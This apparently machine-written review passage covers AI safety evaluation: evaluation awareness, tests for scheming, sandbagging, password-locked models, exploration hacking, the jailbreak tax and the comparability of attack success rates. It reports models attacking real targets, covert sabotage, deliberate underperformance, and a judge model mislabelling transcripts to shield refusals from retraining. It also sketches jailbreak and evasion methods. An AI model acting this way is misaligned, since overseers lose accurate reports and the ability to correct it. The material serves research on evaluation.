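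Two models may get the same score for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so its score of zero might not last if the attack became easier or the model more capable.

### Asking a model what it would do

In the same investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues directly compared what models say with what they do. They took the record of Mythos 5's real run up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, and edited its summary of earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the target.

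After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

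These results support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's criticism of questionnaires, which they say rely on two assumptions. The first is that a model acting through software tools will behave as its answers to short descriptions suggest. The second is that it will behave in other situations as it does in the ones tested. Psychologists check the equivalent assumption for people, for example by testing whether those who describe themselves as extraverted behave that way. Mythos 5 failed such a check even though the questions were about the task it was working on and gave far more detail than a questionnaire would.

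Answers and actions agreed far better in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, but the model only had to be consistent with an answer already in its context. Questionnaires can still show whether a model knows that an action is wrong. Mythos 5's answers suggest that it knew its attacks were wrong, so ignorance is probably not the main explanation for them.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, which means recognising or suspecting a test, can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose that a model spots a share a of all tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves at rate r when it notices nothing. Testers will then observe

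observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If the model spots 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, an observed rate of 1% means a rate of 10% when it believes the situation is real. Of 200 clean runs, only about 20 would be informative, so the upper limit on the rate when it believes the situation is real would rise from 1.9% to 16%.

Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated challenges, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

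A test can also overstate the danger if the model recognises the simulation, because a model that thinks nobody real is involved may do things it would otherwise avoid. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated challenges that its tools were returning made-up results, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret.

Testers can't simply discard such runs, though, because models also mistake reality for a simulation. During the real incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". It often treated weak evidence, such as a project file containing instructions for an AI assistant, as proof that they were simulated, even though many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found pointed towards the target being simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

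Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found a similar pattern in three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only a newer research prototype stopped on its own.

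One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real coding sessions at AISI and one from their imitation of similar tasks. The best model picked out the imitation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive, and imitating the tools better won't change that. This may matter less if equally sensitive real work would make the model just as suspicious, since it would then behave in use as it did in the test.

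How often a model mentions being tested is only a rough guide to how much suspicion affects its behaviour. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs and acted covertly in seven of those 12. It also acted covertly in four of the other eight. The groups are too small to reveal a modest difference, but suspicion didn't prevent the behaviour. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

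### What a single failure proves

Researchers who publish striking failures often defend them as existence proofs. Developers train their models not to deceive the people they work for, even in strange situations, so a single case of deception shows that the training doesn't reliably prevent it. The scenario needn't be typical or the sample large, and search bias doesn't weaken the argument, because the search is meant to find a counterexample. But the model must clearly have understood what it was doing and had an acceptable alternative. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have refused openly. In the main published transcript, it reasoned that it should intervene subtly, and later admitted that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection.

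In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are wary of larger conclusions about scheming. They compare the field to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. In their view, that research attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They recommend that researchers who study scheming avoid the same mistakes.

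Another common complaint is that the set-ups are contrived and leading. The sabotage scenario gives the agent an ethical grievance, a manager who has restricted its right to post, a deadline and an easy way to interfere. A model trained on thousands of stories may just be continuing this one in the obvious way. Lynch and colleagues accept that some of their simulated instructions and tools were unrealistic, but they took care that no character in the leaking scenario suggested going outside the company.

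Both sides can be right, because they are mostly arguing about different claims. One clear failure refutes the claim that training reliably prevents deception, but it doesn't establish why the model deceived anyone. Role play, a misunderstanding or a lasting goal of the model's own could each produce the same transcript, and these causes have very different implications for more capable models.

Changing one condition at a time gives better evidence about motives. In another of the 2026 case studies, models had to judge whether a second model had followed its instructions. In every transcript, the second model had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when it was told that the correct label would help train such refusals out of future models, but only 3.3% of the time when it was told that the wrong label would do so. The transcripts and the correct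 answer were the same in both cases, so the expected consequence must have influenced the label.

This result answers part of the complaint about anecdotes. Search bias can't explain it, because the experiment compares a model with itself. The wording of the task still mattered a great deal. For Mythos Preview, a stricter definition of following instructions reduced wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mainly because the model then often declined to give a label. The experiment also shows a risk in using a model as the judge, since a judge that sympathises with the behaviour may not report it.

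### Evidence about hidden aims

It is hardest to draw conclusions about a model that schemes, because it would try to pass the test. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that searching for bad behaviour may reveal a scheming model but can't do much to clear an honest one. The argument uses a likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more probable a clean result is from an honest model than from a scheming one. By Bayes' rule,

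odds of scheming after a clean result = odds before ÷ likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4, and wants a test that stops 95% of scheming models and only 10% of honest ones. On that test, an honest model would have a 90% chance of a clean result and a scheming model a 5% chance, a ratio of 18. A clean result would therefore lower the odds of scheming to 1 to 72, or a probability of 1.4%.

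Redwood Research doubts that any such test is achievable. Even a method that correctly identifies both scheming and non-scheming models 90% of the time has a ratio of only 0.9/0.1 = 9, which would lower the developer's estimated chance of scheming from 20% to 2.7%. Redwood thinks a ratio of 2 is more realistic, and that would lower it only to 11%.

A scheming model could pass a staged test by misbehaving only when the situation seems to it impossible to fake. For example, it might misbehave only when given a very long work history that includes research papers published after its training. It could also misbehave at random, so rarely that the developer's tests would probably miss it, even though it would still happen many times in use. Forecasting rare failures from near misses would not help if no test prompt came close to triggering the behaviour.

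Searching harder creates another problem, because enough pressure will make almost any model misbehave, honest or not. If an intensive search finds a failure in 99% of scheming models and 95% of honest ones, finding a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, and the developer learns almost nothing about whether the model is scheming. Brittleness under attack is therefore poor evidence about hidden aims, though it can be useful for estimating the risk of misuse.

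The best reply is that a scheming model has to avoid mistakes every time. Redwood itself accepts that early schemers might be careless and easy to trick, and that catching a model in a series of deliberate, incriminating actions would be very strong evidence. A schemer that gave itself away in 1% of scenarios would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 297 of AISI's. Honest models would nearly always pass, so a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of honesty, which is as much as Redwood asks for.

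But if the model slipped in only 0.1% of scenarios, the ratio would be about 1.3. Nobody knows the true slip rate, which depends on how well the model recognises tests. All four models in AISI's later study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so assuming a rate of 1% would be optimistic. Redwood still considers such searches worthwhile, but it recommends that a responsible developer in a hurry put about three times as much effort into other measures that limit what a scheming model could do.

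## Telling a model that cannot from one that does not

If testers can't rule out that a model is scheming, they can still test how much harm it could do. But a model that fails a test of a harmful ability may still have that ability. It may have refused, needed a better prompt or better tools, or deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. The model would respond differently to extra effort in each case, so testers can partly tell these causes apart by pushing harder in stages. They begin with better prompts and examples, move on to tools and larger budgets, then remove refusals, and finally fine-tune the model on the task.

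### What "can" means

Many philosophers have held that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this idea to AI. On their account, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt.

Their running example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. In a dark room he may fail even though he has the skill. He may also succeed without it, because he has memorised the vases in the test or because the forgeries happen to be the ones in poor condition.

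Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require the model to have a mind. Testers can check this by changing the input. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model would give the same answer to 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add. An output counts as an attempt to add if it changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording does.

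The tester then discards every output that wasn't an attempt and scores the rest. If a model refuses 90 of 100 chemistry questions and gets nine of the other ten right, its ordinary score is 9%, but it succeeded in 90% of its attempts. The second figure is a much better measure of its ability in chemistry. But with only ten answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%, and the questions it answered may have been the easy ones.

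Sandbagging is harder to screen out this way. A strong model that imitates a weak one will change its answers when the question changes, just as the weak one would, so its mistakes look like honest attempts. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always settle whether a model is trying, and that testers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

Their definition also makes ability easier to prove than inability. One suitable set of conditions is enough to show that a model can do something, but after a thousand failed prompts the next one might still work. The conditions need some limit, or a model would count as able to do anything that a prompt explained to it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes prompts that supply the ability. For example, a fair test of a model's French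 can ask it to translate words like a professional, but can't include a dictionary in the prompt.

### An upper bound on risk

Developers have to make decisions before anyone has tried every prompt. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* more practically defines a capability evaluation as a way to set an upper bound on how badly a particular model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

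A coding assistant, for example, might plant backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors per month, and builds test tasks that resemble the real work. Testers then get the model to plant as many backdoors as it can, a step called elicitation. From the result, the developer estimates the most backdoors the model could plant in real use.

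When the danger is misuse, this bound holds only if the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research suggests that a hundred full-time contractors would probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might use a model, but no team can stand in for everyone who might improve an open model after its release. Redwood's argument therefore covers only deployments that stay fixed. If methods improve, the developer has to repeat the tests, and repeating them helps only if the developer still controls the weights.

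The remaining assumptions are about the model itself. The developer must list the ways it might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, or copying human methods that suit it poorly, and show that each is unlikely or that training has removed it. Training can remove one of these behaviours only if the behaviour appears during training, lowers the model's score there, and responds to correction.

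Any of these steps can fail for mundane reasons. For example, a developer might have ten dangerous tasks, pick five at random for training, and keep the other five for the test. If the model sandbags only on the task of colluding with other models, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half and the model is never trained on it.

### Prompts, tools and budgets

Better prompts are the easiest thing to try, and can make a large difference. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, gave five Claude models a set of hard science questions. Prompts that let the models reason before answering raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over prompts that asked for the answer directly. On questions that mostly test knowledge of biology, the gain was only one point. A tester who used only the direct prompt would have underestimated the models'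 reasoning far more than their knowledge.

How well a model performs also depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and break a task into parts. AISI reports that on a software engineering benchmark in late 2024, the best scaffolding from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a basic set-up. The gap later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolding had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy. It acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

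Harding and Sharadin think it is largely a matter of convention whether scaffolding software counts as part of the model or part of the test conditions. If the scaffolding is very elaborate, they would treat the model and scaffolding together as a new model.

A test that AISI published in December 2026 shows the effect of a larger budget. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted weakness. The agents had to gain administrative control of its research systems without human guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

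The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, GPT-6 Astra would have failed in at least half its runs, and a reader might have concluded that it lacked the skill.

The result is a lower bound on what the models can do on this network. AISI notes that better scaffolding, more money or a human guide could all improve it, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it could never succeed. The models might achieve less against real companies, because AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a badly configured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones.

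More effort might always help, so testers can't establish an absolute limit on what a model can do. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, put out a call for proposals that asked instead for reliable upper bounds on what agents can do within available budgets. To state such a bound, testers need to know how much effort they have put in, and the funder listed how to measure human work on prompts and scaffolding as an open question.

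### Getting past refusals

A developer can test a helpful-only version of a model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing. Redwood Research expects this training to remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance would appear on many training tasks, where the developer can correct it. The training might not remove sandbagging confined to a few important tests.

Outsiders often have no helpful-only version and must use a jailbreak instead. This can distort the measurement, because a jailbreak may make the answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss. Since it is hard to grade bomb recipes, they made Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

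(normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

where the second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The version with 70 billion weights normally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. Under the most damaging attack, in which a second model kept rewriting the prompt, its accuracy fell to about 8%, a tax of 91%. Other attacks caused almost no loss of accuracy, which shows that the refusals themselves had not damaged the model's maths. The tax had no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded, and it was no lower for larger models.

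Nikolić and colleagues also tested a model's own safeguards. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most maths problems that they had reworded to involve topics like bombs or drug trafficking. Two attacks got it to answer more than 99% of them, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and potions. An attack success rate of 99% can therefore overstate how much useful help an attacker gets.

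The drop in capability that jailbreaks cause is less reassuring for the newest models, because it can be small. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people experienced in attacking real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to think. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under an automated attack that was especially good at evading Anthropic's filters. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

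The two studies disagree about whether better models lose less, probably partly because they used different attacks. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Nikolić and colleagues used no ciphers. But better models also lost less under Zhu and colleagues' other jailbreaks, so decoding can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten prompts with each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

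Jailbreaks may still reduce performance on long tasks. The average drop was 21.8% on the science questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the biology questions that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A tester who relies on a jailbreak could therefore get a fair estimate of what a model knows but underestimate what it can do as an agent.

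### Abilities hidden on purpose

The last resort is to fine-tune the model on the task. To test whether this reveals hidden abilities, researchers first hide abilities in a model on purpose, so that they know which ones are there.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. They knew how much ability there was to recover because they could measure the model's score with the password.

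Fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution.

Training on one subject often unlocked others. When the researchers locked maths and programming together, training on good answers in one restored performance in both, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject outside the locked set was not very effective.

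The lock may have been easier to break than one that arose naturally, because Greenblatt and colleagues added it to finished models by fine-tuning, which often makes only shallow changes. They therefore also trained some very small models with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number.

### A contest between hiders and testers

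Testers looking for sandbagging don't know whether the model is doing it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, recreated this uncertainty with two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

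In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read answers, try prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger called Oak. It missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging.

Redwood Research had suggested that evaluators might detect a sandbagging model because it fails easy questions or scores below the trend set by earlier models. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers because the red team had trained it to reproduce the answer probabilities of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes followed a natural pattern.

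Some honest models, on the other hand, appeared to be underperforming on purpose. An automated analyst thought one might be aiming for a score of about 50% because it had scored 49.9%. The blue team grew suspicious of another because it performed so poorly for its size, but it was a small model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing. Prompting didn't help tell the models apart either, because even unrelated text, such as Bible verses, could raise an honest model's score.

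Tests on activations did better. Classifiers trained to recognise deception gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But habits such as overusing double negatives triggered the classifiers in honest models too, and the blue team didn't trust them.

In the second phase, the team could fine-tune the models. It trained each one on a single correct answer from a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose so sharply that the team confidently identified it as a sandbagger. But the team now classified Oak as honest, and got only two of the five models right. Oak sandbagged on just one set of hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time to train on tasks that involved tools. Training on other tasks had raised all of Cedar's scores but left Oak's hacking score unchanged. When the researchers later trained Oak on one solved challenge, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

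Training the two sandbagging models to stop refusing did not expose them. Afterwards they refused almost nothing, but their scores on most tests fell. Earlier experiments, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), had recovered hidden abilities this way, but Taylor and colleagues point out that such experiments often used training data closer to the test.

One good example of the right task was therefore enough to remove the sandbagging. But a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging, because an honest model also gained 10 points on the science questions, which led the team to accuse it of sandbagging again. Part of such a gain may be luck, because the team trained each model for many rounds and kept the round with the best test score. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 50% by about five points, so the best of many rounds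 will tend to look like an improvement even if the model has learned nothing.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task even without proof of sandbagging. This makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, since the training also corrects for weak prompting. It is much less useful for finding out whether a model is deceiving anyone.

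The experiment's main round covered only two sandbaggers, both made from the same Llama model, so it can't show how often these methods would work. Real sandbaggers might be easier to catch, because a model that has to work out when to underperform may do so in its visible reasoning. But it might be harder to train them to stop sandbagging if they recognise what the training is for. AISI's trends report found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but by late 2025 AISI had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

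### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Testers who use training can also make the opposite mistake, teaching a model something new and then reporting that it could do it all along. Oak may be an example. Training raised its score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so undoing the sandbagging can't account for the whole gain.

Noughts and crosses, one of the tests in the auditing game, is a clearer case. After training on a single won game, most of the models, including honest ones, won almost every time. The opponent always replied with the same moves, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. It had learned only to beat that opponent, not to play the game in general.

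Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes in from its training. Before the model trains on an example, they look at the probability p that it gives to the correct answer. The example then contains

log₂(1/p) bits

of information for that model. An answer the model already expects contains almost none, while a surprising one contains a lot. Excess description length is

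total bits in the n training examples − n × average bits per new example after training

The first part adds up how surprising each example was when the model first saw it. The second part removes the surprise that would remain even after training. The remainder is the useful information that training has put into the model.

Suppose two models start by guessing evenly on questions with four options, a loss of 2 bits per question. Both train on 100 questions and end up giving the correct answer a probability of 90%, a loss of about 0.15 bits. The first model was sandbagging and reaches 90% after one example, so its excess description length is 2 − 0.15, or about 1.85 bits. The second had to learn the subject, and its loss fell steadily over the 100 examples. Its loss averaged 0.92 bits above the final level, so its excess description length is about 92 bits. The two models have the same scores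 before and after training, but the second took in about 50 times as much information.

Bits are also a better unit than examples. The answer to a four-option question can give at most two bits to a model that guesses evenly, while a full page of working can give hundreds. The few hundred multiple-choice questions and the single maths solution that Greenblatt and colleagues used may have differed less in information than in number.

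Experimental results fit the theory. *Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several families of models and tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a few bits from one example were often enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited the information in a different way, by letting training change only a few of a model's weights. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny share of the billions in a typical model.

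But a small number of bits does not prove that the model already had the ability. In noughts and crosses, if the opponent's replies are fixed, the player who moves first has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 945 possible sequences of moves. Picking out the winning one takes fewer than ten bits, which a model with no skill at the game could learn from one example. Donoway and colleagues also warn that some of the information in early examples may teach only the format of the answer. Testers can guard against both problems by using new questions whose answers the examples don't reveal, and by giving the same training to a model known to lack the ability.

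How much the distinction matters depends on who can train the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights gets the same help whether training revealed an ability or taught it, so what matters is how much the training costs. If the weights are secret and users can only send prompts, an ability that the testers taught to their own copy is not a danger in the released model. But an ability that a single training example brings out may be a danger there, because a prompt might bring it out too.

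### When nobody can show the model how

Fine-tuning works well when testers have good answers to train on. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often fell far short of their hidden ability. Adding more of these answers did not close the gap. They note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test.

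Good answers are becoming harder to find as models overtake the experts who would write them. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than PhD biologists on AISI's open-ended questions. Experts can compensate by taking longer, and Redwood Research suggests that a person could spend a week preparing a demonstration of something an agent does in five minutes. But an agent trained to work like a person might do worse, because human methods may not suit it. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did.

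If testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning, which lets the model try many answers and rewards the successful ones. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden programming ability this way, but the approach often failed for maths, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever solved a problem. In each round of one method, the model produced 640 answers and trained on the best 64. If one answer in 100 is correct, a round should contain about six correct answers. If only one in 10,000 is correct, a round has a 94% chance of containing none, which would leave the model with no correct answers to learn from.

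A sandbagging model could deliberately cause this failure by never trying the approaches that work. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Redwood Research thinks testers could often defeat it by telling the model which approach to try and checking that it does. To do this, testers must know of a promising approach, and they may not know of one if the model is better at the task than they are.

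Experiments with planted abilities can't settle how serious this problem is. The researchers know what a password-locked model can do because they chose what to hide. If a model concealed a skill nobody had seen it use, testers would have no score to compare their results with, so they couldn't tell whether they had recovered all of it or only part.

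## Reporting and comparing degrees of brittleness

Testers can rarely be sure that they have found everything a model might do, so they should at least report what they tried. Readers need eight pieces of information to interpret a measurement of brittleness. The table lists them for the test of Claude Fable 5 that Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran in July 2026.

| Item | Entry for Claude Fable 5 |
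|---|---|
| Behaviour and scoring rule | Specific, relevant help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive or cyber harm. An attack counts if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain |
| Model version and safeguards | The model as Anthropic served it in the week of July 13, with medium reasoning in the first stage and high reasoning in any later stage |
| Access | Text chat through Anthropic's programming interface, with no tools |
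| Attack set | 1,500 fixed attacks, of which software assembled 1,000 at random and an expert built 500 |
| Budget and unit | Eight requests per domain for each attack, and more only if it did well; cost in dollars |
| Number of samples | 60,000 conversations in the first stage |
| Effort at failure, or bound | No universal jailbreak found; estimated cost above $14,200 |
| Judge error | Across all models checked, the graders passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes; miss rate for Claude unknown |

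Leaving out any row would change what the result means. Without the scoring rule, for example, a reader might not realise that the test could have produced many harmful answers and still found no universal jailbreak. An attack that worked on three of its eight first-stage requests in every domain would not have advanced past the first stage.

The date matters because one name can cover several versions of a product. Anthropic added a new filter before Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so FAR.AI's result doesn't describe the version first released in June. Settings matter too. Cisco found that switching on reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by almost 45 percentage points.

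If the row on access were missing, someone might apply the $14,200 figure to an agent with tools or to a stolen copy of the weights. The attack set is just as important. In Cisco's tests on GPT-5.4, single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time, while attacks that used a whole conversation succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.1% and 73.4%. For Nova Lite, longer conversations lowered the success rate by 35 points, so no standard correction can convert one kind of result into the other.

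Success rates are hard to interpret without the number of attacks allowed. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If all the test cases were equally vulnerable, each attack would succeed about 0.16% of the time. A reader who mistook 2.3% for the single-attack rate would, on the same assumption, expect at least one of 15 attacks to succeed about 29% of the time.

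When a test finds no failures, the number of samples determines how high the true failure rate could still be. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks limit the true share of universal jailbreaks to about 0.3%, while ten attacks would have limited it only to 26%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it can't. Another 10,000 random attacks of the same kind would lower the 0.3% limit but wouldn't test the model against attackers who adapt to its answers.

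If a report omits the lower bound on the effort required, readers can mistake "not found with this much effort" for "safe". Judge error is the item most likely to be missing, and even FAR.AI's hand check measures it only in part. None of the answers it covered from earlier Claude and GPT models was a successful jailbreak, so it can't show how often the graders would miss one on such models.

### When two success rates are comparable

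Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a published attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the attackers' harmful goals, what the attackers are allowed to do, and what counts as success. By their account, a comparison of two rates is sound if the underlying probabilities are of the same kind (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately estimates its own probability (measurement validity).

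Chouldechova and colleagues show that AI researchers have compared attacks using success rates that were measured in different ways. This is much like declaring a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. For example, Huang and colleagues compared a well-known gradient attack with their own attack, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. They concluded that theirs was more effective because it had a success rate of 89% against a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, while the gradient attack had 31%.

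But their attack had far more chances. For each request they tried 49 settings and collected eight answers with each, or 392 answers in total. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer, and the attack succeeded if that answer was harmful. The gradient attack got one answer per request. If every answer had the same small chance p of being harmful, and the scoring model always found a harmful answer when there was one, 89% would require only

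1 − (1 − p)^392 = 0.89

which gives p ≈ 0.0056. An attack that works on roughly one try in 180 could therefore "beat" one that works on almost one try in three.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the word-picking experiment on two Llama 2 models and found that a single answer was harmful about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings. If the same was true in the original experiment, comparing single tries would have reversed the ranking, with the gradient attack at 31% and the other attack at 20%. This is only suggestive, because the two figures come from separate experiments. A fairer test would also give the gradient attack 392 tries, using the different prompts it produces during its search.

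Higher temperatures hardly changed the average chance of a harmful answer, but they helped an attacker with many tries, because they raised the chance for some requests from almost zero to something small. Repetition alone was a strong attack. Sending each of 160 plain harmful requests 50 times at a very high temperature succeeded for 83% of them. In an earlier study that gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries each on the same model, the best reached 88% and many stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but papers that introduce a new jailbreak should show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

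Even when two tests allow the same number of tries, their requests may not measure what the testers intend. The list of 160 requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the list's ten "political" requests. The test would make a model look dangerous even if it had only given helpful answers to the other nine.

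Judges can also create a difference between two equally safe models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of successes caught × α) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against both models. On answers from model A, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On answers from model B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, yet B looks much worse. Testers who know the error rates for each model can undo the distortion with

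α = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

which gives 50% for both. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, and neither is a figure averaged across models.

When two results are based on different numbers of tries, it is often impossible to make them comparable afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records lacked the detail they needed. Even developers who publish only a summary can keep the result of every try on every request, which lets others recalculate the rate for a different number of tries.

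### Three existing formats

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Each model receives 1,200 harmful prompts, first unchanged and then rewritten with publicly known jailbreak methods. The resilience gap is the difference between the shares of safe answers in the two tests. Across 39 anonymous text models, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, and 35 of the models received a lower grade under attack.

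Testing the same prompts with and without an attack is a good design because it distinguishes a model that was never safe from one whose safety fails under attack. But the gap between the two results is misleading on its own. Of the 12 categories of harm, sexual content had the lowest share of safe answers under attack, at 52.9%, yet it would look the most robust if judged by the gap alone, which was the smallest at 6.4 points. The gap was small because the models did badly even without an attack.

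The judge is a more serious problem. On a set of 921 test items, it passed 17.1% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones as harmful. With those error rates, it should flag 29.7% of a perfectly safe model's answers and more of any other model's, but it flagged only 20.1% when there was no attack. Its error rates must therefore have been different on the unaltered prompts. For the rewritten prompts, the correction formula lowers the measured rate of harmful answers from 39.9% to about 19%, which is close to the uncorrected rate without an attack.

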